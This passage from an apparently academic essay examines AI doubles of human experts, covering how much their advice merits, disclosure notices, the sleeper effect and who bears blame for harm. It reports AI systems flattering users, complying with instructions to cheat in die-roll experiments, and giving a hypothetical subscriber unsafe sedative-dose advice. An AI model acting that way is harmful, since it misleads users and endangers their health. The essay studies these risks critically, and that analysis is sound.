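Walton's list gives no measure of how much a bad answer should weaken an appeal to an expert. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (2016), by Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, addresses this by treating the expert's statement as evidence and applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. In their model, expertise and trustworthiness both affect how likely the expert is to assert a claim if it is true and if it is false. The statement should affect the listener's belief only through the ratio of those two likelihoods. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing appeals to experts were broadly followed the model's predictions.

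The method extends easily to a double. Let *p* be the claim that magnesium tablets would help a certain subscriber sleep, and suppose he initially gives it a probability of 0.50. The specialist says *p* with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. She is therefore 4.5 times as likely to say it if it is true, so his odds should rise from even to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.82.

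Suppose he hears *p* from her double. In 60 per cent of cases, the double says what she would say. In the other 40 per cent, its answer doesn't depend on her views or on the truth, and it says *p* half the time. Then suppose the operator signs its deal with the tablet maker, so that the double always says *p* in that 40 per cent of cases.

| Who says *p* | Probability if *p* is true | Probability if *p* is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
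|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
| Her double | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| Her double after the deal | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 | 1.8 | 0.64 |

A subscriber who trusts the double as much as the specialist will end up at 0.82 in all three cases. After the deal, that is 18 points too high, and he couldn't tell from the conversation. He could fully trust the slanted double if it advised against the tablets, because it does that only when it is reproducing her view. His belief should then fall to 0.11, as if she had told him herself.

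The 60 per cent is the share of cases in which the ordinary double reproduces her view. In the other 40 per cent its answer is as good as a coin toss and agrees with hers half the time by luck, so a company that compared their answers would find 80 per cent agreement. A double that agreed with her on only 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions would be reproducing her view in 20 per cent of cases, and hearing *p* from it should move him from 0.50 to 0.57. Operators who advertise a match rate ought to say what random answers would have scored, as Peng and colleagues did.

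A single agreement rate for the whole product would also mislead the subscriber, who needs the rate for questions like his. The double might agree with the specialist nine times in ten on insomnia, which her lectures cover at length, but hardly ever on sedatives, which they never mention.

### Credit that belongs to the model

Where the specialist's material runs out, a real double will draw on what its underlying language model learned from a good deal of text about magnesium, so its answers there would not be random. Suppose that in those cases it answers *p* with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. After hearing *p* from the double, the subscriber should then put the probability that the claim is true at 0.78, rather than the 0.70 that would be right if those answers were random.

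The specialist had nothing to do with the extra 8 points, though he may be tempted to credit her with them. The same model answering under its own name would have moved him from 0.50 to 0.73. The specialist persona added only another 0.05, taking him to 0.78, but he would probably credit her with the whole increase from 0.50.

When a model is more reliable than an expert, having it imitate her can make its answers less informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain assistant answers *p* with probability 0.95 when *p* is true and 0.1 when it is false. That answer should raise a listener's confidence in *p* from 0.5 to 0.90. If 60 per cent of the simulated expert's answers reproduce a less reliable source, the same answer from the simulation should raise his confidence only to 0.85. This situation will become more common as models improve, and on many factual questions an accurate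 imitation of an expert could be worse than no imitation. Imitating her would still be useful for questions about her own judgement or taste, because she is the authority on those.

### Five personas are not five witnesses

Suppose the subscriber, to be careful, puts his question to the doubles of five different sleep experts, and all five answer *p*. If each is as reliable as the first double in the table, and their errors are independent, he can multiply five ratios of 2.3 together, which gives odds of about 66 to 1 and a belief of 0.985.

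If all five doubles run on the same model, though, their agreement may have a single cause. In the extreme case, whatever makes one say *p* makes them all say it. The other four then add no evidence to the first, so he should stay at 0.70. He is in the position of David, whose two witnesses against Alice had both relied on Eve.

The five answers will usually be partly independent, because good doubles of five real experts would reproduce some of the experts' real disagreements. But even a small chance of dependence should lower his confidence considerably. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the five answers share one cause, and they are otherwise independent, his belief should reach 0.89 instead of 0.985. At 50 per cent, it should reach 0.75, barely more than he would get from one double.

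*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that simulated people's answers often vary much less than real people's, and that minority views become rarer or disappear. A model told to speak as a member of a group tends to give the opinion most commonly associated with that group.

Giving each persona a richer biography does not solve this. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) asked seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured how much the opinions in their answers varied. A single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of the available increase in variety. Adding a name, age, race and home town did not consistently increase it further, and in some models reduced it. Telling a model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. An operator who gives five simulated doctors long life stories instead of one-line descriptions therefore makes them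 look more independent without making their opinions much more varied.

Even varied opinions can share a mistake. Five personas might disagree about bedtimes, screens and afternoon coffee, yet all repeat the same false statement about magnesium because it was common in the model's training data. Yao measured how much opinions varied but not whether they shared errors, which the subscriber would need to know. Asking models from different companies should help somewhat, though they learn from much of the same text.

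### Choosing the panel

People can take agreement among simulated moral traditions as a sign that a conclusion is safe, even though moral questions may have no correct answer to converge on. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) staged two debates that show how much the final vote can depend on which personas take part. In the scenario, an English health service has 32 ventilators for 58 patients, and six personas, all played by OpenAI's o3 model, must choose among four policies. They make opening statements, reply to one another and vote in secret.

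Four personas took part in both debates: a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist. The first debate also included a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, whom Zohny replaced with a Kantian and a legal adviser in the second.

The same policy won both debates by four votes to two. It ranks patients by their chance of survival and settles ties by a lottery weighted towards people from deprived areas and health workers. The matching results are weak evidence that the recommendation is robust, because only one of the four personas present in both debates, the disability-rights advocate, voted for it twice. The nurse and the consequentialist first wanted a policy that lets doctors withdraw a ventilator and give it to someone with better prospects, then switched to the winner in the second debate. The virtue ethicist switched from the winner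 to a policy that forbids such withdrawals.

The simulated consequentialist's change of mind is the most instructive. In the first debate, it calculated that reallocating ventilators would save six to nine more people. In the second, the legal adviser argued that no English legal authority supports withdrawing treatment for another patient's benefit. The consequentialist then included lawsuits, lost public trust and staff trauma in its calculation and reached the opposite conclusion. Both calculations looked precise. A human consequentialist might also revise her estimates after hearing from a lawyer, and that can be a benefit of hearing several sides. But it also means that whoever chooses the panel influences the estimates.

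Zohny ran each debate once, with a setting that lets the model's output vary between runs, so some of the switching may have been chance. Running each panel twenty times would show how much of it was. For now, an ethics committee that uses such a tool would do better to ignore the tally and read the arguments, some of which it may not have considered.

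## Whether users keep in mind that the speaker is simulated

A subscriber should give advice from the sleep specialist's AI double less weight than advice from the specialist herself. To do that, he has to remember the difference when he acts on the advice, perhaps a week later while buying magnesium tablets, but by then he may recall only that she recommended them. The critical-distance view also depends on users remembering that the speaker was simulated. A simulated Singer cannot help people treat a claim as one man's opinion if they later remember it as something they learned from Singer.

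Operators mostly rely on notices to keep users aware that the speaker is artificial, and Character.AI has cited its notices as a legal defence.

### What a notice changes

The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist on sunscreen first tested a notice about the chatbot's reliability. In October 2023, 508 people read an exchange in which the chatbot, ChatAI, explained the nanoparticles in some sunscreens. Half also read that its data sources were unknown and its answers might be unreliable. The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

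Many people apparently missed the notice, since 55 per cent of participants failed a question about whether they had seen one. Excluding them did not reveal an effect, but only about 230 participants remained, too few to detect a small effect.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) made their notice much harder to miss. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the conversation and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label on a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim of persuading them.

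Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. Of the people shown the label, 97.8 per cent remembered it afterwards, so it did not fail because they overlooked it. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label. Nearly 30 per cent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

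Users of a labelled double are in much the same position. The third group learned something new, and they argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. A notice on the sleep specialist's double might therefore have more effect if it said "A tablet maker pays for some recommendations" or "Dr So-and-so has not read this answer". Nobody has tested those notices. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that people may get used to such a disclosure, and that its honesty depends on the operator who writes it. Such a notice would presumably make good advice less persuasive too, much as the warning about ChatGPT's politics left more people with mistaken economic beliefs.

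Warning people about a chatbot's faults does not always protect them from its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel of theirs with a chatbot secretly instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that this could harm their relationships. Both lowered trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people remained about as sure that they had been in the right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 0.2 standard deviations on those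 outcomes, but its results match those of many label experiments, in which ratings of the speaker changed more than beliefs did.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. The warning, "may agree with you even when you are wrong", was also too vague for readers to know whether they were wrong in a particular case. The campaign's card named the claim that the chatbot would push, so readers knew what to resist.

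A person can also know what a notice says without feeling that it is true. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews with users of AI companions. One man said that his companion knew she was virtual, and added, "I also know it myself, but I still feel that she exists." Another participant's companion would "come home" with earrings or shoes, and many participants said that theirs had claimed to be real. A banner has to counteract months of such messages. Users may find it even harder to keep in mind that a living expert's double is simulated, because the expert exists. Gabby Bernstein's subscribers, for example, can forget that she isn't the one answering without believing in an imaginary person.

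### The sleeper effect

A notice that works at first may wear off. During the Second World War, Hovland and two colleagues studied American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) recounts that the gap in opinion between these soldiers and others who had not seen it was larger after nine weeks than after five days. Hovland's team called this delayed increase the *sleeper effect* and suspected that viewers had first discounted the film because of its source and later forgotten the source.

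But most of the Yale students who read articles attributed to Oppenheimer or Pravda could still name the source weeks later, so Hovland and Weiss thought the students had stopped connecting the message with its source, rather than forgotten the source. If they were right, a subscriber will say he uses an AI double if asked, but may not think of this when he thinks about magnesium.

The sleeper effect soon entered the textbooks, but Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, could not reproduce it. In seven attempts with 656 people, they showed videotaped arguments against the widespread use of penicillin, against annual medical check-ups or for huge doses of vitamin C. They discredited the arguments by attributing them to a "nature therapist" who opposed modern medicine, or by warning that the content was not necessarily factual. About two weeks later,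 agreement was no higher than it had been right after the video. The seven attempts together would very probably have detected a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale.

Gillig and Greenwald reread the earlier laboratory studies of the sleeper effect, in which a message from a distrusted source becomes more persuasive over time. They found no statistically significant rise of this kind in any of the studies, including the Yale experiment, though trusted sources did reliably lose their advantage. They concluded that if the effect existed, they did not know where to find it.

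Greenwald later helped to find the sleeper effect in a series of 17 experiments, reported in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988). In the first 16, people read short messages about products or public policies on a computer, and the researchers varied when they revealed that a source was unreliable. Agreement rose slightly with time across 13 tests in which the disclaimer came after the message, but not across 13 tests in which it came before or alongside the message. In the last experiment, which had a six-week delay, agreement again rose only when the disclaimer came after the message, and the rise was statistically significant for only one of two versions of the message.

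The researchers concluded that the effect is most dependable when people first pick out the important arguments, then learn of a reason to doubt them, and then immediately rate how trustworthy the source is. In their explanation, the message and the doubt at first push opinion in opposite directions with about equal force, but the doubt fades faster. Information that comes first tends to last longer, so a doubt raised before the message should not fade in this way.

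Kumkale and Albarracín combined the available studies and found broadly the same pattern. Agreement rose over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt were initially strong. It rose more when people learned the reason for doubt after the message, and when they were willing and able to think about the message. Careful readers are therefore susceptible too, since someone who thinks hard about a good argument for magnesium will remember it well, perhaps for longer than he remembers who paid for it.

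Advertising labels can similarly lose their effect over time. In *Source memory for advertisements*, people found product claims much less credible when they were labelled as advertising, but the label made far less difference when people rated the claims again later. Notices can also get separated from the text. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* raises the case of someone who sees a news story with a "disputed" tag and later receives it from a friend without the tag. A user who copies the simulated Singer's answer into an email also separates it from its notice.

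### Forgetting the argument and remembering the expert

All of this work assumed that people forget the speaker sooner than the argument, but they may remember a famous speaker longer than the argument. In *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators*, Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento (2017) observe that most middle-aged Americans probably remember that Michael Dukakis was governor of Massachusetts, but very few remember his arguments on prison reform.

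Researchers showed students two advertisements for an invented campus political party, one describing its candidates and the other its platform. Some students saw impressive candidates with a weak platform, which included spending leftover tuition fees on student government banquets and installing cameras so that students could check the queue at the registrar's office. Others saw unimpressive candidates with a good platform, which included more financial support for students with high marks. The researchers then drew students' attention to either the candidates or the platform, for example by asking questions about one of them.

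After 45 minutes, students who had focused on the candidates liked the party with impressive candidates and a weak platform more than they had at first. Those who had focused on the platform showed the traditional sleeper effect, liking good proposals from poor candidates more over time. A third experiment found both patterns on another topic after two weeks. Whether people better remembered the speaker or the arguments helped explain the changes.

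A named persona encourages people to focus on the speaker. A subscriber to an AI double of Tony Robbins hears his voice and sees his face. If the double gives her a poor reason for quitting her job, she may notice at the time that the reason is poor, but a month later remember only that Robbins was in favour. If a plain assistant gave the same reason, she would have no admired speaker to remember.

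### Before or after the advice

The timing of a notice may matter even when people have had no time to forget it. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a fictitious news report about a waterworks shutdown. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. When participants learned who was speaking before they read each statement, a credible accuser left them more convinced of the company's guilt, and a credible retraction left them less convinced. When they learned it afterwards, the source made no difference, even though they knew it before giving their final judgements. The researchers propose that people build a picture of events as they read and do not go back to revise it.

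None of these experiments used a simulated expert, so the table gives an inference from each work about notices that give users some reason to doubt a double's advice.

| Work | Notice before the advice | Notice after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gillig and Greenwald | Agreement stays low | Probably the same, though they did not compare timings |
| Pratkanis and colleagues | Agreement stays low | Agreement starts low and rises as the doubt fades |
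| Kumkale and Albarracín | Little or no rise | Agreement rises most among people who thought hard about a strong argument |
| Albarracín and colleagues | Poor advice may gain force later if users concentrate on the expert | The same |
| Hey and colleagues | Users give the advice less weight | The notice has little effect |

The last row seems to conflict with the second, since a late notice cannot lose its effect if it never had one. But Pratkanis and his colleagues had people rate the source's trustworthiness as soon as they learned about the source, which probably forced them to take it into account. Few apps will ask users for such a rating. Whichever result holds, an operator who wants a notice to work should show it before the message.

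A plain AI label may create no doubt for users to forget, since it did not reduce persuasion in the campaign experiment. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions did create doubt. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed them before the conversation, which is the timing most of this research supports. They measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so it is unknown whether the protection lasted.

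### Advisers with a bad record

Users might not need a notice if they could learn from experience how far to trust a double. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how well people do this. Participants answered 30 questions with definite answers, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, who argued for an answer the researchers assigned. In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

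| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI adviser | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI adviser | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI adviser | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI adviser | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

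The AI adviser's record mattered only when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Otherwise, an adviser that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times. In the third experiment, participants began the last conversation with a correct answer and were on average 95 per cent confident in it. Nearly half of those who had received no feedback still gave it up after talking to an adviser that had been wrong every time before.

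Trust in the AI was also high before it had any record. In the fourth experiment, it persuaded 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation. After four correct answers it persuaded 90 per cent, not a significant increase, and after a mixed record only 55 per cent. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out trusting an AI adviser and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes. A fairer comparison, in which the AI was equally likely to be right in both conversations, showed a barely significant rise from 74 to 90 per cent. So a good record may build some trust, though most of it was there from the start.

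For human advisers, the record made no significant difference. The researchers called every adviser "an advisor", but 94 per cent of the people who had talked to the AI recognised that it was an AI. People may expect software to behave more consistently than a person, so that its past performance would better predict its future performance. Alternatively, the human advisers may have earned little credit for being right because they explained their answers badly. One defended a correct answer by claiming that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

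None of the advisers in these experiments had a name or a reputation, so the results may not apply to an expert's double. If people already trust an unknown AI this much, a famous name may add little at the start. It could make more difference after a mistake. A subscriber who thinks of Matthew Hussey's double as Hussey may judge it as participants judged the human advisers, and hardly react to its record. But if participants ignored those advisers' records only because the advisers explained themselves badly, users would not ignore the record of a fluent double. A famous name could even make mistakes more damaging, because users would have expected better.

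In either case, users of a double rarely get the kind of feedback that mattered in these experiments. Someone who ends a relationship on the advice of Hussey's double will never know how the relationship would have gone otherwise. A subscriber to the sleep specialist's double will notice whether he sleeps better, but the cause may be a new job or giving up coffee. The operator could supply some feedback by asking the specialist to mark a sample of the double's answers and showing subscribers the ones she rejected. The experiments suggest that this would make subscribers trust the double less, which gives the operator a reason not to do it.

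## Who is responsible for advice given in someone else's name

Suppose the sleep specialist's double tells the subscriber who asked about halving his sedative, "Yes, half is fine for most people", and he halves his dose. Cutting some sedatives too quickly can cause seizures, and a few days later he has one at work. The real specialist would have sent him to the doctor who prescribed the drug.

Suppose also that the specialist, who has written two popular books, licensed her name to the app for 30 per cent of the fees. Before the launch she read and approved twenty sample answers, none of them about medication. The app's company instructed the double to sound warm and always give a clear answer. It could have limited the double to topics she had covered, but chose not to because subscribers dislike refusals. The language model comes from a large developer that has never heard of her. The subscriber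 knew he was talking to an AI.

### Goffman's three roles

When a specialist gives advice in person, it is obviously her advice. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided this ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The *animator* utters the words. The *author* chooses the ideas and the wording. The *principal* is the person whose position the words state and commit them to. One person usually fills all three roles, but a clerk who reads a deposition aloud is only its animator. At a summit, an interpreter may utter a sentence that a speechwriter wrote and that commits a president.

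In the sedative case, the software is the animator. Authorship is harder to assign, because the model produced the sentence under the operator's instructions, drawing on the specialist's books and much other text. The app presents the specialist as the principal by putting her name and face on the reply, but she has never held that half a dose is fine for most people, and she doesn't know that anyone has received this advice. The operator profits from the reply but does not appear in it.

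Responsibility is easier to assign when an assistant reports someone's view. If a plain assistant answers, "She would probably say that half is fine", the specialist is only a character in its sentence, and the claim about her is the assistant's. Goffman called this *embedding*. He observed that people can drop the "she said" and still be understood as quoting. A double drops it in every message, so the user has to remember that it is implied.

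Listeners hold people to account for words that someone else utters. *Interactive Footing* (Goodwin, 2007) analyses a conversation in which a woman called Ann tells a story about a remark by her husband, Don. Don has to answer for the remark even though Ann is the one repeating it. He can at least complain if she misquotes him, but the specialist an AI speaks as can't, because the conversation is private.

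### Dividing the blame for the sedative

Goffman's roles help describe who seems to endorse the advice, but who ought to be held responsible for it depends more on what each party controlled, knew, gained and agreed to.

| Party | Control | Knowledge | Benefit | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | trained the model and set its defaults for medical questions | knows that models give bad medical advice, but not about this app | a fee for use of the model | lets businesses build personas |
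| Operator | wrote the prompt and chose not to limit the topics | can read the conversations and expect questions about pills | most of the subscription | chose to sell the product |
| Specialist | could have insisted on limits or refused | knows the drugs, but saw only twenty answers | 30 per cent of the fees | agreed to lend her name, but not to this advice |
| Subscriber | decided what to swallow | knew it was an AI, but not that withdrawal was a risk | hoped to sleep better | accepted the app's terms |

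The operator deserves most of the blame. People who use a sleep app often take sleeping pills, so the operator had good reason to expect the question, and it could easily have blocked the answer. The specialist also deserves some blame. She knew best what patients ask about sedatives, but she approved her AI double without finding out how it would answer those questions.

The developer's share of the responsibility depends on how common the mistake is. If people using dozens of apps get advice from its model to halve their doses, only the developer is in a position to notice the pattern and correct it. The subscriber made the final decision and could have called his pharmacist. But he was paying for knowledge he didn't have, so it would be harsh to blame him much for lacking it.

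These shares need not add up to a fixed total. The operator's carelessness is no more excusable because the specialist was careless as well.

### If the facts were different

If the specialist had died before anyone built the app, she would have had no control over it and would deserve no blame. Her heirs might license her name and take her 30 per cent. They would then take on some of her responsibility but lack her knowledge of the drugs, so they would have a strong reason to insist that a qualified doctor test the double. The operator would also have to be more careful, because she could no longer add a lecture when researchers discovered a new risk. Permission in her will would make the use of her name more respectful but would not make the advice safer.

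If she were alive and had never consented, she would be a victim of the operator, like the writers in the Grammarly case. The subscriber's injury would be the same. Once she found out about the double, she would have good reason to warn people, since they would listen to her, but she would hardly be to blame for the seizures of those who missed the warning.

The subscriber's share of responsibility grows most if he wrote the persona's instructions. Suppose he opens a general chatbot and types, "Answer as this sleep specialist would, and don't tell me to see a doctor." He controls the persona, knows that it consists of one sentence, and has deliberately removed a safeguard. But he still knows nothing about sedative withdrawal, and the company behind the chatbot decides whether a user's sentence can remove a warning about prescription drugs. If he publishes the persona and a stranger halves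 her dose on its advice, he is in much the same position towards her as the operator was towards him.

### Whether responsibility follows control

Most of these judgements would follow from the principle that whoever controls the product is responsible for what it tells people. This principle is also practical, because it puts the burden on the party best able to prevent another seizure.

No human chose the sentence about half a dose, so no human controlled it, if control means choosing the words. The operator asked for warm, clear answers and might have been as shocked by the sentence as the specialist. But people can be responsible for a kind of harm without choosing the particular instance, as when someone lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground and it bites a child.

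There is also some evidence that vague instructions make misconduct easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls, paying them one cent per point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others used software, which they controlled by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

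About 95 per cent of the people who reported their own rolls were honest. The figure fell to about 75 per cent for those who wrote rules, 50 per cent for those who chose example data and 15 per cent for those who used the dial. A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think that the dial let people profit from cheating without having to ask for it explicitly.

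An operator that tells its AI double to keep subscribers happy is doing much the same thing as a participant who turned the dial in the experiment. The operator never wrote "approve risky dose changes", but a model told to please people may approve them anyway. If operators were responsible only for their explicit instructions, they would have a reason to keep those instructions vague. The comparison is limited because the experiment tested cheating for small sums and didn't involve giving advice or using someone else's name.

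In a further study, the researchers gave human workers and language models instructions that 390 people had written in ordinary language. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. The human workers were much more likely to refuse, even though they earned more by complying. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more. Still, a human assistant answering the specialist's mail might well have balked at approving half a dose. An operator that replaces the assistant with software removes that check and ought to supply another.

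A specific ban seems to work better than an appeal to good values. The most effective warning the researchers tried was a statement at the end of the user's instructions that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective. For the sleep app, "Never tell anyone to change a prescribed dose" would probably protect people better than "Act responsibly".

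### What an expert's endorsement covers

A second principle is that anyone who endorses advice shares responsibility for it. The specialist was paid to lend her name, and the subscriber trusted the answer because of it, so she should share the blame when the answer hurts him.

Peter Singer's endorsement of his chatbot covers some of its answers better than others. Ghose released the chatbot together with Singer, who had read and criticised its answers. Ghose takes Singer's willingness to release it as proof that he authorised it, but treats its authenticity as a separate question. Singer later wrote that "there is nothing it gets really wrong". Readers could fairly hold him to that if the chatbot badly misstated his views on charity. But people have also asked it for recipes, and nobody would blame Singer if one failed.

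Singer's disagreement with the chatbot about roundworms supports the main objection, which is that an expert who approves a product has not approved every sentence it will produce. The specialist could say the same about the sedative. But if experts are responsible only for what they have reviewed, the safest course for them is to review nothing.

A reasonable answer to the second problem is to judge an expert by what a careful person in her position would have checked before lending her name. A careful sleep specialist would surely have tested her AI double with a few questions about sleeping pills. A novelist whose double chats about her plots would need to check much less. This standard also answers part of the first objection, since the specialist could have foreseen the question without foreseeing the exact wording of the double's reply.

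### Whether the user accepted the terms

On a third view, people who talk to a simulated expert can't complain about the advice, because they asked for a performance and received one, just as if they had hired an actor to play a doctor. People learn about such performances early. Goffman remarked that parents speak for teddy bears and toy robots, which teaches children that words need not belong to the person uttering them.

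This argument is convincing when the user wants the performance itself. A man who asks a simulated Kant to be merciless about his novel has little reason to complain if the criticism hurts his feelings. The sleep app, however, sold advice. Its subscriber accepted that the specialist was simulated, but he didn't agree to receive false information about his medicine, and the app gave no notice of that risk.

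A published exchange with wellness author Deepak Chopra's chatbot shows how an operator's promise and a chatbot's disclaimer can conflict. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Digital Dharma*, Chopra argues that AI can serve as a modern-day guru without the personality cults that often form around human ones. He launched the chatbot in November 2025, based on 95 of his books and thousands of videos, at 50 cents per half hour or $10 a month.

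Liz Bucar, a professor of religion at Northeastern University, describes trying Deepak Chopra's chatbot in *How Deepak Chopra's AI spirituality is hijacking spiritual hunger* (Religion News Service, 2025). She pointed out that gurus traditionally have obligations to their students and asked what obligations the chatbot had to her. It replied that it was "not a guru in the traditional sense". She then asked why she should follow Chopra's guidance, given his documented contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The chatbot referred to "external affiliations or misunderstandings" and told her, "Your discernment and personal journey are what truly matter." When she asked whether Chopra's own morality mattered, it returned to her awareness and reflection.

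Bucar thought the chatbot was refusing all accountability. A more generous reader could say it was encouraging her to think for herself, as supporters of critical distance would want. But a doctor who leaves a decision to the patient still owes the patient accurate information, and a spiritual teacher presumably owes students something too.

It is also unclear whose disclaimer this was. If it was Chopra's, he was taking back in conversation part of what his book offers. If it was the operator's, the company was stating its terms in Chopra's voice. If neither of them wrote or approved it, it was only software output, and reading it can't have led Bucar to release anyone from an obligation.

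Bucar argues that religious denominations can at least defrock their clergy, while the wellness industry has no licensing boards or complaint processes. She asks who takes responsibility for a chatbot's dangerous advice, and answers, "Nobody." Someone can be responsible even if there is nowhere to complain, but that may make little practical difference to an injured user. An operator could start by naming a person who reads complaints and has the power to change the double.

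### Developers' rules for playing a part

Developers publish rules on how their models should behave, including when the models play a character. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had revised its rules around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value requires the model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. OpenAI sets the outer limits, operators direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

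The 2025 edition of the Spec made honesty a default that users can set aside, for instance by asking for role-play. A double playing a doctor at a user's request can therefore say "in my clinic" without breaking the honesty rule, even though it has no clinic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new edition similar in substance and notes that users can still override rules at that level. He contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules with the focus on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The two companies treat role-play in much the same way. Anthropic's constitution applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions, so a part that Claude plays at a user's request doesn't count as lying. But Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

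An exception for role-play makes sense for a user who wants to hear Aristotle argue that the Sun goes round the Earth. It fits the sleep app badly, because the operator assigned the role, and the subscriber really wanted to know about his dose and took the answer as sincere.

Other rules apply more directly to his question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to give information on medical, legal and financial matters but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. Under that rule, the double should have explained the risk of withdrawal and sent him to his doctor. Operators could change the rule for their own products, and if this operator did so, it is responsible for that decision. If it left the rule in place and the model ignored it, more of the blame belongs to the developer. The same edition told models not to pretend to know what a distressed user is going through, which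 would rule out much of what a simulated life coach might say.

Operators could also keep their instructions secret. The model was not supposed to mislead users by following hidden instructions unless the operator had explicitly marked them as confidential. If a user asked about confidential instructions, the model should normally refuse to answer rather than lie. OpenAI's example is a hidden instruction never to use the word "delve". So if a tablet maker had paid for the double's recommendations, a subscriber who asked about it might have got only a polite refusal, which is better than a lie but would not have told him about the payment.

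OpenAI admits that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models from six companies followed published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, averaging 84 per cent on Claude's constitution, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent. Those models are out of date, but an operator that relies on the developer's rules to prevent dangerous answers still risks giving them to its subscribers.

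### When users blame the adviser

The subscriber harmed only himself. Suppose instead that a dating coach's AI double tells a man to read his girlfriend's messages, and he does. Saying that his coach told him to is a poor excuse. Advice excuses people mainly when the adviser knew something they didn't, and he could tell without a coach that her messages were private.

People use other people's opinions to avoid taking responsibility for their own. Gill (2023), in *Footing*, describes a patient who wanted her doctor to know that she had received blood transfusions in the 1980s and had never been tested for AIDS. She presented the worry as her children's and laughed as she repeated their questions. This let her raise the subject without seeming to ask for a test she might not need. Similarly, a man who wants to move out could tell his wife that his coach thinks they need some space. An AI double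 of a famous coach would give him an impressive name to cite and would always be available.

The experiments give only partial evidence on whether an AI adviser makes people feel less responsible. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) cites work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. People who received this approval were less willing to take responsibility for what they had done. Approval from ordinary chatbots had this effect, so approval from a double instructed to be agreeable could plausibly have it too.

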